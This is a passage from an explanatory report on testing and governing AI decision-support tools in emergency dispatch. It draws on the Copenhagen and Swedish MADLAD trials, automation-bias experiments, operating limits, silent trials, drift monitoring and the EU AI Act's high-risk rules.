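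Adding explanations to the screen might not help. Amann and colleagues cite experimental evidence that explanations may not make people more likely to follow a model and can make its mistakes harder to spot. Blomberg and colleagues say in hindsight that they should have trained the dispatchers more. Training can also work without a model. *Swedish dispatchers' compliance with the American Heart Association performance goals* cites research by Hardeland and colleagues in which teaching, simulated calls and feedback raised recognition of cardiac arrest from 89% to 95%. Those figures are not directly comparable with Copenhagen's, but they are evidence for training that a centre can consider when choosing between training and software.

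The same dispatchers handled calls in both groups, a flaw that may have hidden some benefit. They could have learned from the alerts and become better at recognising arrests without them.

### Choosing between waiting patients in Sweden

The Swedish trial, MADLAD, studied a different decision, which arose when at least two low-priority patients were waiting and one ambulance became free (Spangler, Morelli and colleagues, 2026, *Machine learning assisted differentiation of low acuity patients at dispatch*). The trial ran from February 2021 to December 2024 in Uppsala, and Västmanland joined for the last six months. The two regions have about half a million inhabitants and 32 ambulances at peak hours.

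A nurse had already questioned each caller and decided that the patient needed an ambulance without lights and sirens. The ambulance dispatcher then followed these steps:

1. The dispatcher checked whether anything other than the patients' condition should decide the matter, such as distance or a patient lying outdoors in the cold. If so, the situation stayed out of the trial. It also stayed out if the calls had come in more than 30 minutes apart.
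2. The dispatcher selected the waiting patients on the screen and pressed a button, and software assigned the situation at random to the tool or to normal practice.
3. With the tool, a coloured mark showed which patient had the highest risk score. Red meant that the model was more confident and orange that it was less so. Under normal practice, the system stored the scores without showing them.
4. In both groups, the dispatcher talked to the nurses who had taken the calls and then sent the ambulance.

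The model uses gradient boosting, in which decision trees are trained one after another, each correcting errors left by the earlier ones. Its 2,367 inputs are mainly the answers the nurse recorded and the words in her free-text notes. It predicts whether the crew will find something abnormal on first examination, whether they will drive to hospital with lights and sirens, whether they will give treatment, and whether the patient will enter hospital within 72 hours or die within 30 days. The risk score combines the four predictions with weights of 4, 2, 1 and 1.

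An earlier version of the model had done well on old records. Spangler, Hermansson and colleagues (2019), in *A validation of machine learning-based risk scores in the prehospital setting*, trained it on Uppsala patients from 2016 and 2017 and tested it on 13,595 patients from 2018. Its scores ranked patients by hospital outcome with an AUROC of 0.70 to 0.79, compared with 0.51 to 0.66 for nurses' priorities. The task in MADLAD was harder because nurses had already judged all the patients to be low priority.

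The researchers used the National Early Warning Score (NEWS) to judge whether the right patient got the ambulance. NEWS adds up points for abnormal vital signs such as pulse, temperature and level of consciousness, so a higher score means a sicker patient. The researchers calculated it from the ambulance crew's first measurements, and the crews did not know which group the patient was in. They counted a choice as correct if the first ambulance went to the patient with the highest score.

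When both waiting patients had the same score, either choice counted as correct, so choosing at random would have been correct 55.7% of the time. Dispatchers were correct in 62.5% of situations under normal practice, only about seven points better than chance, and in 68.3% with the tool, nearly 13 points better.

### How firm the Swedish result is

An odds ratio compares the odds of a correct choice in two groups. In MADLAD it was 1.28 in favour of the tool, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.00 to 1.63. The success rate under normal practice was 62.5%, so the interval runs from no improvement to a success rate of about 73%. The best estimate is one more correct choice in every 17 situations.

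The lower end of the interval is so close to no effect that small technical choices can change whether the result is statistically significant. Spangler and colleagues filled in missing vital signs with statistically plausible values that depend partly on random numbers. They acknowledge that changing the starting point of the random number generator can make the result significant or not significant.

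The trial was also too small. The researchers had planned for 1,500 situations but stopped at 1,245 usable ones because one researcher needed the trial for a doctoral thesis. Stopping for that reason is less worrying than stopping because the results looked good. The larger problem is that even 1,500 was too few. Records and simulations had suggested that dispatchers would be right 65.3% of the time and the model 70.3%. By the standard formula for comparing two proportions, an 80% chance of detecting that difference requires about 1,370 situations in each group. With 1,245 in total, the chance was slightly below one half.

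The trial excluded a third of the 1,845 situations that dispatchers had entered. In 250, a patient declined to take part after receiving a letter about the study. In another 350, the dispatcher ran a new comparison with the same patients before any ambulance had left. Of these, 200 had started in the group without the tool, which suggests that some dispatchers tried again hoping to see its advice. The groups were already uneven before the exclusions, with 969 situations assigned to the tool and 876 to normal practice. A fair random process would produce a split at least that uneven only about 3% of the time. The patients in the two groups were similar, so the effect on the result may be small, but Lee and colleagues judged the trial at high risk of bias.

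Spangler and colleagues argue that using NEWS as the yardstick is fair to the dispatchers because the model was trained to predict other outcomes. However, they chose the risk score's weights to make it behave like NEWS. Compared with dispatchers, the model favoured patients with breathing difficulty or fever, conditions that tend to produce a high NEWS. A dispatcher who sent the ambulance to a patient with severe pain and normal vital signs would have been marked wrong. A second measure, built from the four outcomes the model predicts, gave a similar result (69.6% with the tool and 63.0% without), but it favours the model even more directly.

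The researchers retrained the model twice with newer data, once when monitoring suggested that its scores were becoming less accurate and once when the second centre joined. They found no steady decline in accuracy after that. An agency that installs the software without monitoring and updating it therefore shouldn't expect the same result.

The records forecast an advantage of 5.0 percentage points and the trial found 5.8, but the two figures measure different things. The forecast compared the model's own choices with the dispatchers', as if dispatchers would always follow the model, and in the trial they often didn't. If they had, 72.2% of choices would have been correct, an advantage of 9.7 points. The forecast was therefore too low for the model alone, and the result came close to it because dispatchers departed from the model's advice. The trial's interval ran from zero to about 11 points,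 so it would also have fitted a forecast of two points or of ten.

### When dispatchers overrode the tool

Dispatchers in MADLAD sent the ambulance to the patient with the highest risk score in 80.9% of situations when they could see the mark, compared with 54.0% when they couldn't. Unlike the Copenhagen alerts, the tool clearly changed decisions.

One likely reason is that dispatchers in Sweden had already stopped to make a choice and had asked for the comparison. In Copenhagen, the alerts interrupted conversations, and four out of five were false. The Swedish tool also ranked patients who would all eventually get an ambulance, so following bad advice meant a longer wait for one of them.

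Dispatchers overrode the tool's choice in about 126 of 660 situations. By the trial's own measure, following the tool every time would have produced about 26 more correct choices overall. This analysis was not part of the original plan, and some of the overrides may have had good reasons that NEWS does not capture. Still, the result does not support the idea that dispatchers were catching the tool's errors.

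Dispatchers also did not use the colour of the mark to decide when to disagree with the model. Its choice was correct in 78.5% of situations marked red (confident) and 67.4% of those marked orange (uncertain), but dispatchers followed it about equally often (81.7% and 80.3%). If they had followed every red recommendation and kept their actual decisions on the orange ones, 71.8% of choices would have been correct, almost the same as if they had followed the model every time. A service could therefore leave the uncertain cases to its dispatchers with little loss of accuracy, provided that they accept the confident recommendations.

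Dispatchers with the tool also decided faster. The median time from pressing the button to sending the ambulance was 96 seconds, compared with 202 seconds under normal practice. Faster decisions help the patient who goes first, but they may also mean that dispatchers and nurses discussed the cases less, which would leave fewer chances to notice a bad recommendation. The trial did not record what they discussed.

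### When the advice is wrong

Neither trial deliberately gave dispatchers wrong advice, which would be hard to justify on live calls. Experiments with scripted cases can do so to measure automation bias, the tendency to follow a machine's advice when it is wrong.

Mastrianni, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *To Recommend or Not to Recommend*, tested 35 doctors and other clinicians from six American health systems on 12 scripted cases of badly injured children. The researchers based the cases on real patients at one hospital and chose ones where the right treatment was hard to judge. Participants listened to a spoken report of about 90 seconds, then had 30 seconds to decide whether the child needed a blood transfusion and whether the child needed brain surgery. They had no help in three cases, saw an on-screen summary of the findings in three, and saw a summary followed by a recommendation on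 each decision in the other six. The researchers played the part of the AI and made three of each participant's 12 recommendations wrong. Participants knew that the system could make mistakes but not how often.

Recommendations seemed to improve decisions. The odds of a correct decision were 1.80 times as high with an AI summary and recommendations as with no help (95% CI 1.21–2.70). Digital Watch's *AI shows promise in supporting emergency medical decisions* gives the accuracy as 64.4% with the summary and recommendations, 56.3% with the summary alone and 55.8% with no help. The difference between the summary with recommendations and the summary alone was not significant.

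The recommendations may not explain all of the improvement in accuracy. They appeared only after the spoken report had ended, and participants settled most of their answers before then. Those early answers were right 64% of the time in the cases with recommendations and 55% in the cases with only the summary, although the two screens were identical up to that point. The early answers exclude wrong ones that participants later corrected, which explains some of the difference but probably not all of it.

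In a third of the decisions, participants had moved on before the recommendation appeared. Those who saw it rarely changed their answers. When the advice was correct, participants corrected only 15 of 66 wrong answers. When it was wrong, they changed two of 31 right answers to wrong ones. Committing to an answer first seems to have protected participants from bad advice, but it also kept them from using good advice.

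Participants who had not yet answered when wrong advice appeared did worse, giving six right answers and six wrong ones, but that is too few answers to prove anything. Mastrianni and colleagues found that wrong recommendations had no significant effect on accuracy, but their analysis included decisions made before any recommendation was visible, which would make such an effect look smaller.

Radiologists who saw the advice from the start were far more easily misled. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of how AI affects clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists graded 50 mammograms with suggestions from what they believed was a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists graded 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 19.8%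 when it was wrong. Even very experienced radiologists dropped from 82.3% to 45.5%. Radiologists reading mammograms aren't doing triage with a frightened caller on the line, so the size of the effect may be different for dispatchers.

The experiment closest to dispatch used summaries of calls to an invented crisis line. Adam, Balagopalan and colleagues (2022), in *Mitigating the impact of biased artificial intelligence in emergency decision-making*, asked 438 clinicians and 516 other people to choose between sending medical help and calling the police. Every summary described a man in a mental health crisis, and the researchers varied his race and religion at random. They told participants to call the police only if they thought he might become violent.

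Without advice, neither clinicians nor participants without clinical training were more likely to call the police for Black or Muslim men. The researchers then trained a language model to recommend the police more often for those men. When the model gave direct instructions, such as to call for police help, clinicians' odds of calling the police were 1.54 times as high for African-American men as for white men, and 1.49 times as high for Muslim men as for men whose religion the summary did not mention. Participants without clinical training showed the same pattern. Everyone was free to disagree with the model, but its bias still affected their decisions.

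When the same biased model only flagged a risk of violence, without recommending an action, the racial and religious differences disappeared. But softer wording also weakens good advice. With an unbiased model, a direct recommendation multiplied clinicians' odds of calling the police by 2.74, and a flag multiplied them by 1.57. The Copenhagen alert was closer to a flag, since it reported a suspected cardiac arrest, while MADLAD's mark pointed to a particular patient. The wording may partly explain why dispatchers followed one tool and not the other, although the trials differed in many other ways. Adam and colleagues used written summaries that stated the man's race, and an accent or a name might affect people differently.

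Some experiments can't detect automation bias. *Decision effect of a deep-learning model* describes a simulation in which emergency physicians at a Korean hospital decided whether children who had fallen needed a head scan. The researchers wanted to know how often physicians changed their decision to match a model, so they used only cases in which the model was right. A physician who followed the model blindly would therefore have decided every case correctly.

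### Why accuracy and a right to override are not enough

The accuracy of a person working with a tool depends on three quantities. Let m be the share of cases in which the tool is right, g the share of those cases in which the person's final decision is right, and b the share of the remaining cases in which the person's final decision is right. Then:

- Joint accuracy = m × g + (1 − m) × b

A benchmark or replay test measures only m. A right to override allows b to be above zero but doesn't make it high, and overriding at the wrong moments lowers g. The trauma and mammogram experiments show how different b and g can be. The trauma figures below cover only decisions where the participant saw a recommendation.

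| | Trauma clinicians | Inexperienced radiologists |
|---|---|---|
| Advice was right (m) | 74% | 70% |
| Decision right after right advice (g) | 65% | 80% |
| Decision right after wrong advice (b) | 51% | 20% |
| Decision right overall | 61% | about 62% |

Both groups would have done better by following the advice every time. The trauma clinicians lost accuracy mainly by ignoring good advice, while much of the radiologists' loss came from accepting bad advice. A manager who saw only the bottom row might order the same training for both groups, but telling the trauma clinicians to be more sceptical would probably make them less accurate. The similar totals are a coincidence, because the tasks were different and the researchers chose the error rates. But both experiments show that letting an expert make the final decision does not guarantee a result at least as good as the tool's.

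An override improves a decision only if the person can tell when the tool is wrong. This is easiest when the person knows something the tool doesn't, such as that a patient is lying in the snow. MADLAD's dispatchers dealt with such facts before they asked for the tool's advice. They then had to judge from much the same information that the model had used, and their overrides did not help.

Disagreeing with a tool can also carry personal risks. Some of the clinicians in the trauma study worried that ignoring a recommendation could cause distrust in the team or be used against them in court. One surgical trainee expected to be more afraid to contradict the system in a real emergency, because they would assume it had learned from best practice. Others said they had ignored the recommendations altogether. Two people with the same formal authority may therefore use that authority in opposite ways.

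Dispatchers also have nothing to override when a tool fails to give an alert. The Copenhagen model missed about 166 cardiac arrests. A dispatcher who has come to rely on alerts might take the lack of one as a sign that the patient's heart is beating. The trial's main comparison can't show whether this happened, because the trial included only calls with an alert.

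## How to turn test evidence into operating limits

Dispatchers can't reliably catch a tool's errors one call at a time, so an agency also has to decide in advance which cases the tool may advise on. Operating limits are the stated conditions under which staff may use the tool, and they should be based on what the tests covered. If researchers have tested a tool only on adults, for example, the limits should exclude children, however good the results were.

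### What the limits specify

Most of the limits describe cases: the task, the patients, the languages callers may speak, the types of incident, and the information staff must enter before the tool gives advice. Others cover the number of cases waiting, the network connection and the number of staff on duty, because a tool that did well in a quiet centre may do worse in a busy one. The agency also has to set the confidence level below which the tool withholds advice, decide what staff do when that happens, and list the events that suspend use until someone has investigated.

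Staff or software must be able to check each limit at the moment of use. They can check "aged 18 or over, with a completed form", but two dispatchers will interpret "not for complex patients" differently.

For decades, aircraft flight manuals have given each aircraft's maximum weight, its highest safe speed and whether it may fly in icing conditions, and pilots must stay within those limits. Developers of automated vehicles define an operational design domain, the conditions they designed the driving system for, such as motorways in daylight and dry weather. A vehicle leaving its domain hands control to a driver or, if it is highly automated, brings itself to a safe stop.

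This model is hard to apply to emergencies. A pilot can read the airspeed from a dial, but a dispatcher may not know that a call is outside the limits until the crew arrives. A rule that limits the tool to patients who aren't critically ill is useless if the purpose of the call is to find out who is. MADLAD, the Swedish trial, avoided this problem by relying on facts already on the screen, such as the priority a nurse had assigned.

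An emergency service also can't stop or wait for better conditions, as a pilot often can to avoid icing, so its fallback has to be a working service with enough trained people to run it. A storm may exceed several limits on the same night, since it can bring more calls, unfamiliar injuries, broken phone masts and absent staff.

A tool's operating limits have to stop at conditions that testers have already observed, which may be well short of what the tool could handle. Test pilots deliberately approach an aircraft's limits, and engineers then add a margin, but nobody can overload a dispatch centre with real patients to find out where a tool fails.

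### When the tool should give no answer

A tool can also withhold advice on a case inside its limits when its confidence is low. Researchers call this abstention. A higher confidence threshold usually means fewer errors among the cases the tool answers, but it answers fewer cases. Two quantities describe the trade-off:

- Coverage = cases answered / all cases
- Selective error rate = wrong answers / cases answered

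MADLAD's red (confident) and orange (uncertain) marks can illustrate the trade-off.

| Who decides | Coverage | Tool's selective error rate | Correct choices overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dispatchers, under normal practice | 0% | – | 62.5% |
| The tool when confident, dispatchers otherwise | about 43% | 21.5% | 71.8% |
| The tool, always | 100% | 27.8% | 72.2% |

Spangler and colleagues calculated the last two rows after the trial, assuming that dispatchers had followed the advice. The 43% follows from their other percentages. Excluding more than half the cases lowered the tool's error rate by less than a quarter.

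The middle row also overstates how well abstention would work, because dispatchers had seen the orange mark on the uncertain cases and mostly followed it. If the tool had shown no advice on those cases and dispatchers had done only as well as under normal practice, about 69% of choices would have been correct. For this tool, showing uncertain advice with a warning looks better than hiding it.

Abstention reduces errors only if staff are more accurate than the tool on the cases it passes to them. Those cases tend to be hard, so staff's average accuracy is a poor guide to how well they will handle them. Each abstention also gives a dispatcher more work, and a tool that abstains on half its cases will add that work even on the busiest nights.

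An agency should set the threshold from observed error rates rather than a model's reported confidence, which was too high in the German hospital study. A threshold can't replace fixed rules. A model trained on adults may assign high confidence to a wrong answer about a child, so software should reject children's cases before that model scores them.

### Specimen limits for an ambulance-priority tool

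MADLAD's inclusion and exclusion rules are a good starting point for operating limits, because they define the cases covered by the only randomised trial of this kind of tool. The example below is for the two Swedish centres that took part.

| Item | Specimen limit | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Task | Suggest which waiting patient gets the next free ambulance; the dispatcher decides | The task in the trial |
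| Population | Adults with a Swedish personal identity number and a nurse-assigned priority of 2A or 2B (no lights and sirens) | Inclusion rules |
| Languages | The nurse questioned the caller in Swedish, without an interpreter | Precaution: the planned subgroup checks covered age, sex and complaint, but not language |
| Required inputs | A completed question form for every patient in the comparison | Inclusion rule |
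| Incident types | Calls received within 30 minutes of each other, with no overriding factor such as distance or a patient lying in the cold; no major incidents | Exclusion rules; the ban on major incidents is a precaution |
| Workload | Two or three patients per comparison | The trial averaged 2.2 |
| Connectivity | If no advice appears within ten seconds, staff go ahead without it | Precaution, after the server failures in Copenhagen |
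| Staffing | One ambulance dispatcher and at least two nurses; the dispatcher consults the nurses before deciding | Staffing and procedure in the trial |
| Confidence | Show red and orange marks; never send an ambulance automatically | The accuracy figures above |
| Fallback | The dispatcher and nurses choose without the tool | Normal practice in the trial |
| Suspension | A rewritten question form, an untested update, accuracy below an agreed floor, or a serious incident that may involve the tool | Partly the trial's monitoring, partly precaution |

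Several of these limits are precautions without direct supporting evidence. An agency should label them as precautions so that later managers know which limits they could relax if new data supported doing so.

The model's required inputs limit where it can be used. Of its 2,367 inputs, 1,432 are words or pairs of words that appeared more than 500 times in nurses' notes. A centre that writes its notes differently would give the model unfamiliar data, even if its patients were the same. Only a few Swedish regions use the question form, so a centre elsewhere would have to retrain the model and test it again.

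The population rule can disadvantage tourists and recent arrivals, who often have no Swedish identity number. If one of them is waiting with two people who have one, the tool will compare only those two, and a hurried dispatcher may send the ambulance to whichever one it marks. The safest rule is to use the tool only when it can score everyone who is waiting.

There is reason to monitor patients with fever or breathing difficulty, but not yet to exclude them. Of 41 complaints, these were the only two that still helped to predict vital signs after the researchers accounted for the risk score. However, testing 41 complaints at the usual 5% threshold would be expected to produce about two such findings by chance.

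In MADLAD, software enforced the inclusion rules, so dispatchers could not select a patient who didn't meet them. The exclusion rules depended on the dispatchers' judgement, and such rules are easier to apply loosely. Software can also miss cases. The researchers wrote code to put repeated comparisons in the same group as before, but it missed repeats in which the dispatcher had added another patient.

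Dispatchers also chose when to use the tool. The two centres handled 51,782 potentially eligible patients during the trial, and dispatchers entered 4,207 of them (about 8%) into comparisons. Running the tool automatically on every queue would be a different use, and the trial provides little evidence about it.

### From scenarios to wider use

Evidence usually builds in stages, and each stage can justify only the next step. *Reporting guideline for the early stage clinical evaluation of decision support systems* (Vasey, Nagendran and colleagues, 2022) describes such a sequence for medicine: computer tests, silent evaluation, small-scale live use, large comparative studies, and continued surveillance. The guideline, known as DECIDE-AI, came from a consensus of 151 experts and covers the first live stage.

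Scenario tests come first, and their results can justify rejecting a tool or moving it on to a replay test, but not using it for live advice. DECIDE-AI makes the same distinction, reserving the word "clinical" for work with actual patients and excluding scenario-based simulation.

The agency can use a replay test on its own records to set a provisional threshold and estimate how many alerts staff would get per shift. If the results are good enough, they justify a silent trial. Old records can't directly show what would have happened if staff had followed the tool. *AI as an intervention* recommends estimating this with a statistical method called off-policy evaluation, but the method needs past cases in which staff made the choice the tool would have made. For example, if nobody ever sent the second-nearest ambulance, the records can't show how that would have turned out.

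In a silent trial, the tool runs on live cases and staff don't see its output. *The silent trial* (Kwong, Erdman and colleagues, 2022) describes one at a children's hospital in Toronto. The model used ultrasound images to predict which infants with a swollen kidney would need surgery. Its AUROC was 0.90 on images held back from training but 0.50 on live cases, no better than chance, and at the chosen threshold it flagged every kidney.

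The team first suspected a difference in the patients, since the new ones were younger and more of their obstructed kidneys were on the right. Adding age and side to the model raised the AUROC only to 0.51. The main cause was the file format, because the training images were JPEGs and the new ones were PNGs. After the team saved the new images as JPEGs, the AUROC rose to 0.85, and after retraining it reached 0.91 in a second silent trial. A dispatch tool could fail the same way if a new phone system compressed callers' voices differently.

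A silent trial can justify letting a system advise on low-risk cases if somebody has checked its output against what really happened. Of the 75 such trials covered by *A scoping review of silent trials for medical artificial intelligence*, far fewer reported checking outputs against the facts on site than reported technical scores. No formal guidelines exist for these trials, although a project called CANAIRI is working on some. Its leader, Melissa McCradden, wants silent trials to become mandatory, according to the University of Adelaide's *Calls for global guidelines for safer AI use in medicine*. Testers should also record delays, missing data and how often a patient is of a type the model doesn't support, as *Artificial Intelligence for Precision Antiarrhythmic Drug Therapy in Atrial Fibrillation* proposes for heart medicine.

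Live advice should begin where a mistake does least harm. Spangler and colleagues chose low-priority patients for this reason. They excluded callers whom the nurse had referred elsewhere, because a mistake about them might mean no ambulance came at all. American centres that start with non-emergency calls follow similar reasoning. In the opinion piece *Governing AI in emergency communications*, Ramos, a police chief, argues for expanding in phases from there.

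DECIDE-AI, a reporting guideline for early live studies, is most useful at this point. It asks researchers to describe the intended users, how they handled missing data, how they defined a significant error, every change to the tool and how often staff disagreed with it. An agency could turn most of these items directly into limits. But Vasey and colleagues warn that following the guideline doesn't make a study sound. They also treat a comparison group as optional in these studies, because small studies can rarely measure a benefit. A good early live study therefore justifies a larger trial and continued use within the same limits, but it doesn't justify claiming that the tool helps patients.

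Before widening use, an agency should run a comparative trial, and then it should relax one limit at a time. To add children or a second language, it should repeat the replay test and silent trial for that group. Spangler and colleagues go further, suggesting that developers may safely pursue tools of similar accuracy for higher-risk patients, although they say MADLAD did not establish whether the tool works for such patients. Developing and silently testing such a tool would be safe, but using it to give live advice on higher-risk patients would need separate evidence.

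### How many cases show that misses are rare

Suppose a tool misses a share p of cardiac arrests. The chance that it misses none of n independent arrests is (1 − p)^n. Setting that chance to 5% gives the highest miss rate that is still compatible, at 95% confidence, with a record of no misses:

- Upper limit on the miss rate = 1 − 0.05^(1/n), or about 3 / n

To show with 95% confidence that a tool misses fewer than 1% of cardiac arrests, a test needs about 300 arrests with no misses. In Copenhagen, where Blomberg and colleagues found about one arrest in every 152 calls, that would take about 46,000 calls, or roughly four months. A centre with 20,000 calls a year would need more than two years. If the tool missed one arrest, the test would need about 474 arrests, or 72,000 calls. Someone would also have to find the misses, which the Danish researchers did by linking calls to a national register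 of cardiac arrests.

The Copenhagen model would have quickly failed a strict 1% rule. It missed 15% of cardiac arrests, so it would typically have missed one of the first seven. But the dispatchers missed 22.5%, so the rule would have excluded a model that recognised more arrests than they did.

How strict the limit on misses should be depends on what happens after a miss. If the tool only adds alerts and dispatchers question callers as carefully as before, a patient whose cardiac arrest it misses is no worse off than without the tool. If the tool can downgrade or close a call, a patient it misses may not get an ambulance. The 1% limit makes sense for a tool that can downgrade or close calls, and might even be too lenient.

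MADLAD's monitoring committee identified no patient safety problems, and the analysis included 660 situations in which dispatchers could see the tool's advice. By the same formula, serious problems could still occur in up to about 0.45% of such situations, even if staff had reported every problem.

### Events too rare to test

This approach doesn't work for mass casualty incidents. The casualties of one crash share the same rescuers, radio faults and kinds of injury, so they are no more independent than test cases from one template. If an agency wants to predict how the tool will do in the next disaster, the independent unit is closer to the incident than to the patient. After one incident without a serious failure, the exact formula gives an upper limit of 95% on the share of incidents in which the tool would fail seriously. After three such incidents, the limit is 63%. Getting it below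 10% takes about 29, and a region with one mass casualty incident a year won't reach that number while the software is still in use.

Regions could pool their results. Fifty regions with one incident each per year would reach 300 incidents in six years, if they all used the same version of the tool and recorded outcomes in the same way. Such consistency is unlikely, but agencies could begin at low cost by running the tool in every major incident without showing responders its output, and keeping that output with the patients' later records.

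Testing a tool on records of past disasters gives quicker but weaker evidence. Records of the Californian train crash, for instance, could show whether a tool can handle notes that paramedics wrote under pressure, but they would be evidence from only one incident.

Agencies can also build a simulator from everyday records and use it to simulate larger incidents. Legemaate, van den Bogaert and colleagues (2025) describe one for the Amsterdam fire service in *FIRESCORE*. They compared it with ten years of building fires and asked the service's experts whether it reacted sensibly to changes, such as removing a fire engine from a busy station. The simulator behaved as the experts expected in 14 of 15 scenarios. It was less accurate on routes crews had seldom driven, where it overestimated travel times, partly because it assumed fire engines travel at the speed of ordinary cars.

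The simulator's data excludes historical response times above 20 minutes, because most were recording errors. That is reasonable for everyday fires, but a disaster would produce many real delays of that length, so the simulator provides much weaker evidence about an earthquake than the good evidence it provides about an ordinary week.

Full-scale exercises, with real crews and actors as casualties, can show things that records can't, such as whether staff can read the screen outdoors, whether the radio link holds and whether anyone remembers the fallback. The organisers can also switch the tool off halfway through and watch what happens. Exercises can find faults in the procedure, but they can't show that the tool sorts patients correctly, because the actors aren't injured, everyone knows it is an exercise, and even a large service can run only a few a year.

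Another option is to limit the tool to clerical or reversible tasks during a disaster. It might transcribe radio messages or keep a list of free hospital beds. A wrong bed count can still send an ambulance to a full hospital, but a clerk can check the list against the source. When a major incident ties up many fire engines, the Amsterdam software proposes moving idle ones to empty stations to cover as much of the region as possible. It also shows the dispatcher alternatives with slightly more or fewer moves, where they exist. These moves are reversible because an engine at the wrong station can drive back, whereas rescuers may not return in time to a casualty they have tagged black.

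Plan length is a natural limit for software that plans analyses of disaster data. Chen and colleagues gave language models tasks that needed one to nine steps, and accuracy fell sharply beyond two. The first error in a failed plan was most often the wrong tool or a wrong input or output. An agency could let the software draft plans of one or two steps and have an analyst confirm the choice of tool before anything runs. The check is still needed because the models made mistakes even on short plans.

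The last option is to switch the tool off when someone declares a major incident. This prevents new errors by the tool, but staff who normally use it must then work without it when the work is hardest. This is acceptable only if they have practised without it. Until there is better evidence, the most defensible arrangement is to leave clerical and reversible functions on, and to have the tool record its advice on sorting casualties without showing it to staff.

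### The cost of waiting

Delaying a tool for more testing can also lead to deaths, for example when a dispatcher misses a cardiac arrest that the tool would have recognised. An imperfect tool only needs to improve on present practice, which can be poor, as it was at the Californian crash.

The Copenhagen trial allows a rough estimate of the harm from withholding alerts during a silent trial. When the system hid its alerts, dispatchers missed 9.5% of the cardiac arrests that the model had flagged. At that rate, dispatchers would miss about 17 flagged arrests in a silent trial of 46,000 calls. But dispatchers who saw the alerts recognised only 2.6 percentage points more arrests, a difference that may be due to chance. Showing the alerts would therefore have led to about five more recognitions, and possibly none. The harm depends on how staff use the advice, which a silent trial can't measure.

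A staffing limit may forbid the tool in a rural centre with one call-taker at night, where help is scarcest. Spangler and colleagues think that a model as accurate as theirs might help more in centres where call-takers have less training than Swedish nurses. That is plausible but untested, and less experienced staff might also follow bad advice more often.

Random assignment, as in both dispatch trials, is the best compromise when the likely harm is small, because half the cases get the advice immediately. Such trials are not practical for mass casualties. There, the argument that withholding the tool loses lives is strong for reversible uses, because a bad suggestion does little harm. It is much weaker for casualty sorting, because nobody knows whether the tool would do better or worse than the rescuers.

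### Drift and updates

A tool can drift outside its limits even if no one changes it, because patients, staff habits and record-keeping change. MADLAD's committee watched for this drift by tracking the correlation between risk scores and the vital signs that crews measured later. The first retraining came only ten months into the trial. The later finding of no steady decline does not rule out a slow one, because the 95% confidence interval for the monthly change in correlation ran from −0.01 to 0.01. A fall of 0.01 a month would add up to 0.12 in a year.

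Outcome data also accumulate slowly. Copenhagen's model handled about 70 cardiac arrests a month. If its sensitivity fell from 85% to 75%, missed arrests would rise from about 10 to 17 a month, and staff might need a couple of months to confirm the change. Alert counts can show some problems sooner. The model gave about 12 alerts a day, so a day with 30, or none, would justify an immediate check. These counts can reveal a broken input but not a gradual loss of accuracy, so an agency needs to monitor both alerts and outcomes.

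Advice that works can also distort measurements of the model's accuracy. If patients with high scores get ambulances sooner, crews examine them earlier in their illness, and their vital signs may look better than the model predicted. An agency can keep a comparison group by hiding the advice on a small random share of low-risk cases, which also gives staff regular practice with the fallback.

Each warning sign needs an agreed response, such as suspending the tool when its accuracy falls below a stated minimum. El Arab, Mustafa and colleagues (2026), in *Clinical AI Beyond Development*, found that monitoring was easier to act on when it was tied to corrective steps like these. They found only 18 studies or reports to review, with little direct evidence from live use and much of it from radiology, so the right minimum and how often to check remain matters of judgement.

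Strictly, test evidence for one version of a tool does not carry over to the next, and if the vendor updated every three months, even Copenhagen could never complete its 46,000 calls on a single version. In practice, the agency can run the old and new versions on the same recorded calls and study the differences. The Copenhagen model caught about 944 arrests during the trial. If an updated version also caught every one of them, the 3/n rule would put the share of previously caught arrests that it now misses below about 0.3%. A short silent run should follow, because recordings may not reveal a fault like the one with the image files in Toronto. The agency should also keep the recordings from the vendor and replace some of them each year, or developers may tune the tool to the test.

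## Who may authorise use, and what the law and vendors forbid

An agency that has set operating limits for a tool may still need someone else's permission to use it. Authorised use means using a tool for a purpose and in a setting that a regulator, vendor or responsible agency has approved. Under most rules, the tool's maker or the agency using it gives the first approval, and outside authorities step in later, if at all. The duties that apply to a tool also depend heavily on how its maker describes it, so they can differ greatly between two tools built on the same model.

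### What the EU counts as high-risk

The EU's AI Act, passed in 2024, puts its heaviest duties on AI systems that it classes as high-risk. Under point 5(d) of Annex III, these include systems that evaluate and classify emergency calls, systems that dispatch police, firefighters or medical aid or set priorities for dispatching them, and systems that triage emergency patients. *How the AI Act Will Shape the Future of Emergency Services*, a guide from the European Emergency Number Association (EENA), explains that the Act does not ban these systems but sets conditions for them.

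Calling a product decision support does not take it off the high-risk list. Under the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), classification depends only on the product's intended purpose, regardless of human involvement. One example, which closely resembles the Copenhagen system, is software that listens to a call and helps the call-taker recognise a life-threatening emergency. The guidelines classify it as high-risk even though the call-taker makes the decision.

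Software that only transcribes calls is not listed as high-risk, even if it picks out keywords. But police software that uses those keywords to judge urgency is high-risk. A vendor could make its transcription software high-risk with a small update, such as one that turns the transcript red when a caller says "not breathing".

The entry can also cover disaster management. Each member state decides which bodies count as emergency services, and the European Commission suggests these may include operations centres for disaster risk and organisations for search, rescue and evacuation. The entry covers forecasting software only if its purpose is to decide when or where to send responders.

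These readings may change. Addleshaw Goddard, a law firm, notes that the guidelines are not binding and that only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. The firm still expects national authorities to follow the guidelines. EU AI Regulation Decoded (2026), a newsletter, reports that the Commission plans to adopt the final version by the end of 2026.

### The exemption for narrow tasks

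Article 6(3) lets a provider, the company or body responsible for developing a system, exempt a listed system that poses no significant risk. The system must do one of four things: perform a narrow procedural task, improve work a person has already completed, detect departures from earlier decision patterns without replacing human review, or prepare for an assessment someone else will make. A system that profiles people, using personal data to evaluate things such as their health or behaviour, can never be exempt.

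*Essential Services*, a European Commission web page of worked cases, gives two wildfire examples that show how fine the distinction is between high-risk and exempt software. Software that clearly recommends how to allocate staff against a fire is high-risk, even though it only supports human decisions. Software that interprets weather data to help a commander decide where to place firefighters in advance is exempt, because analysts and the commander evaluate and confirm the result. A person decides in both cases, so the difference is how close the output comes to being the decision itself, which is hard to tell from a product description. For example, a map that ranks districts by threat can be used for preparation, but a tired coordinator may use the same map as a dispatch list.

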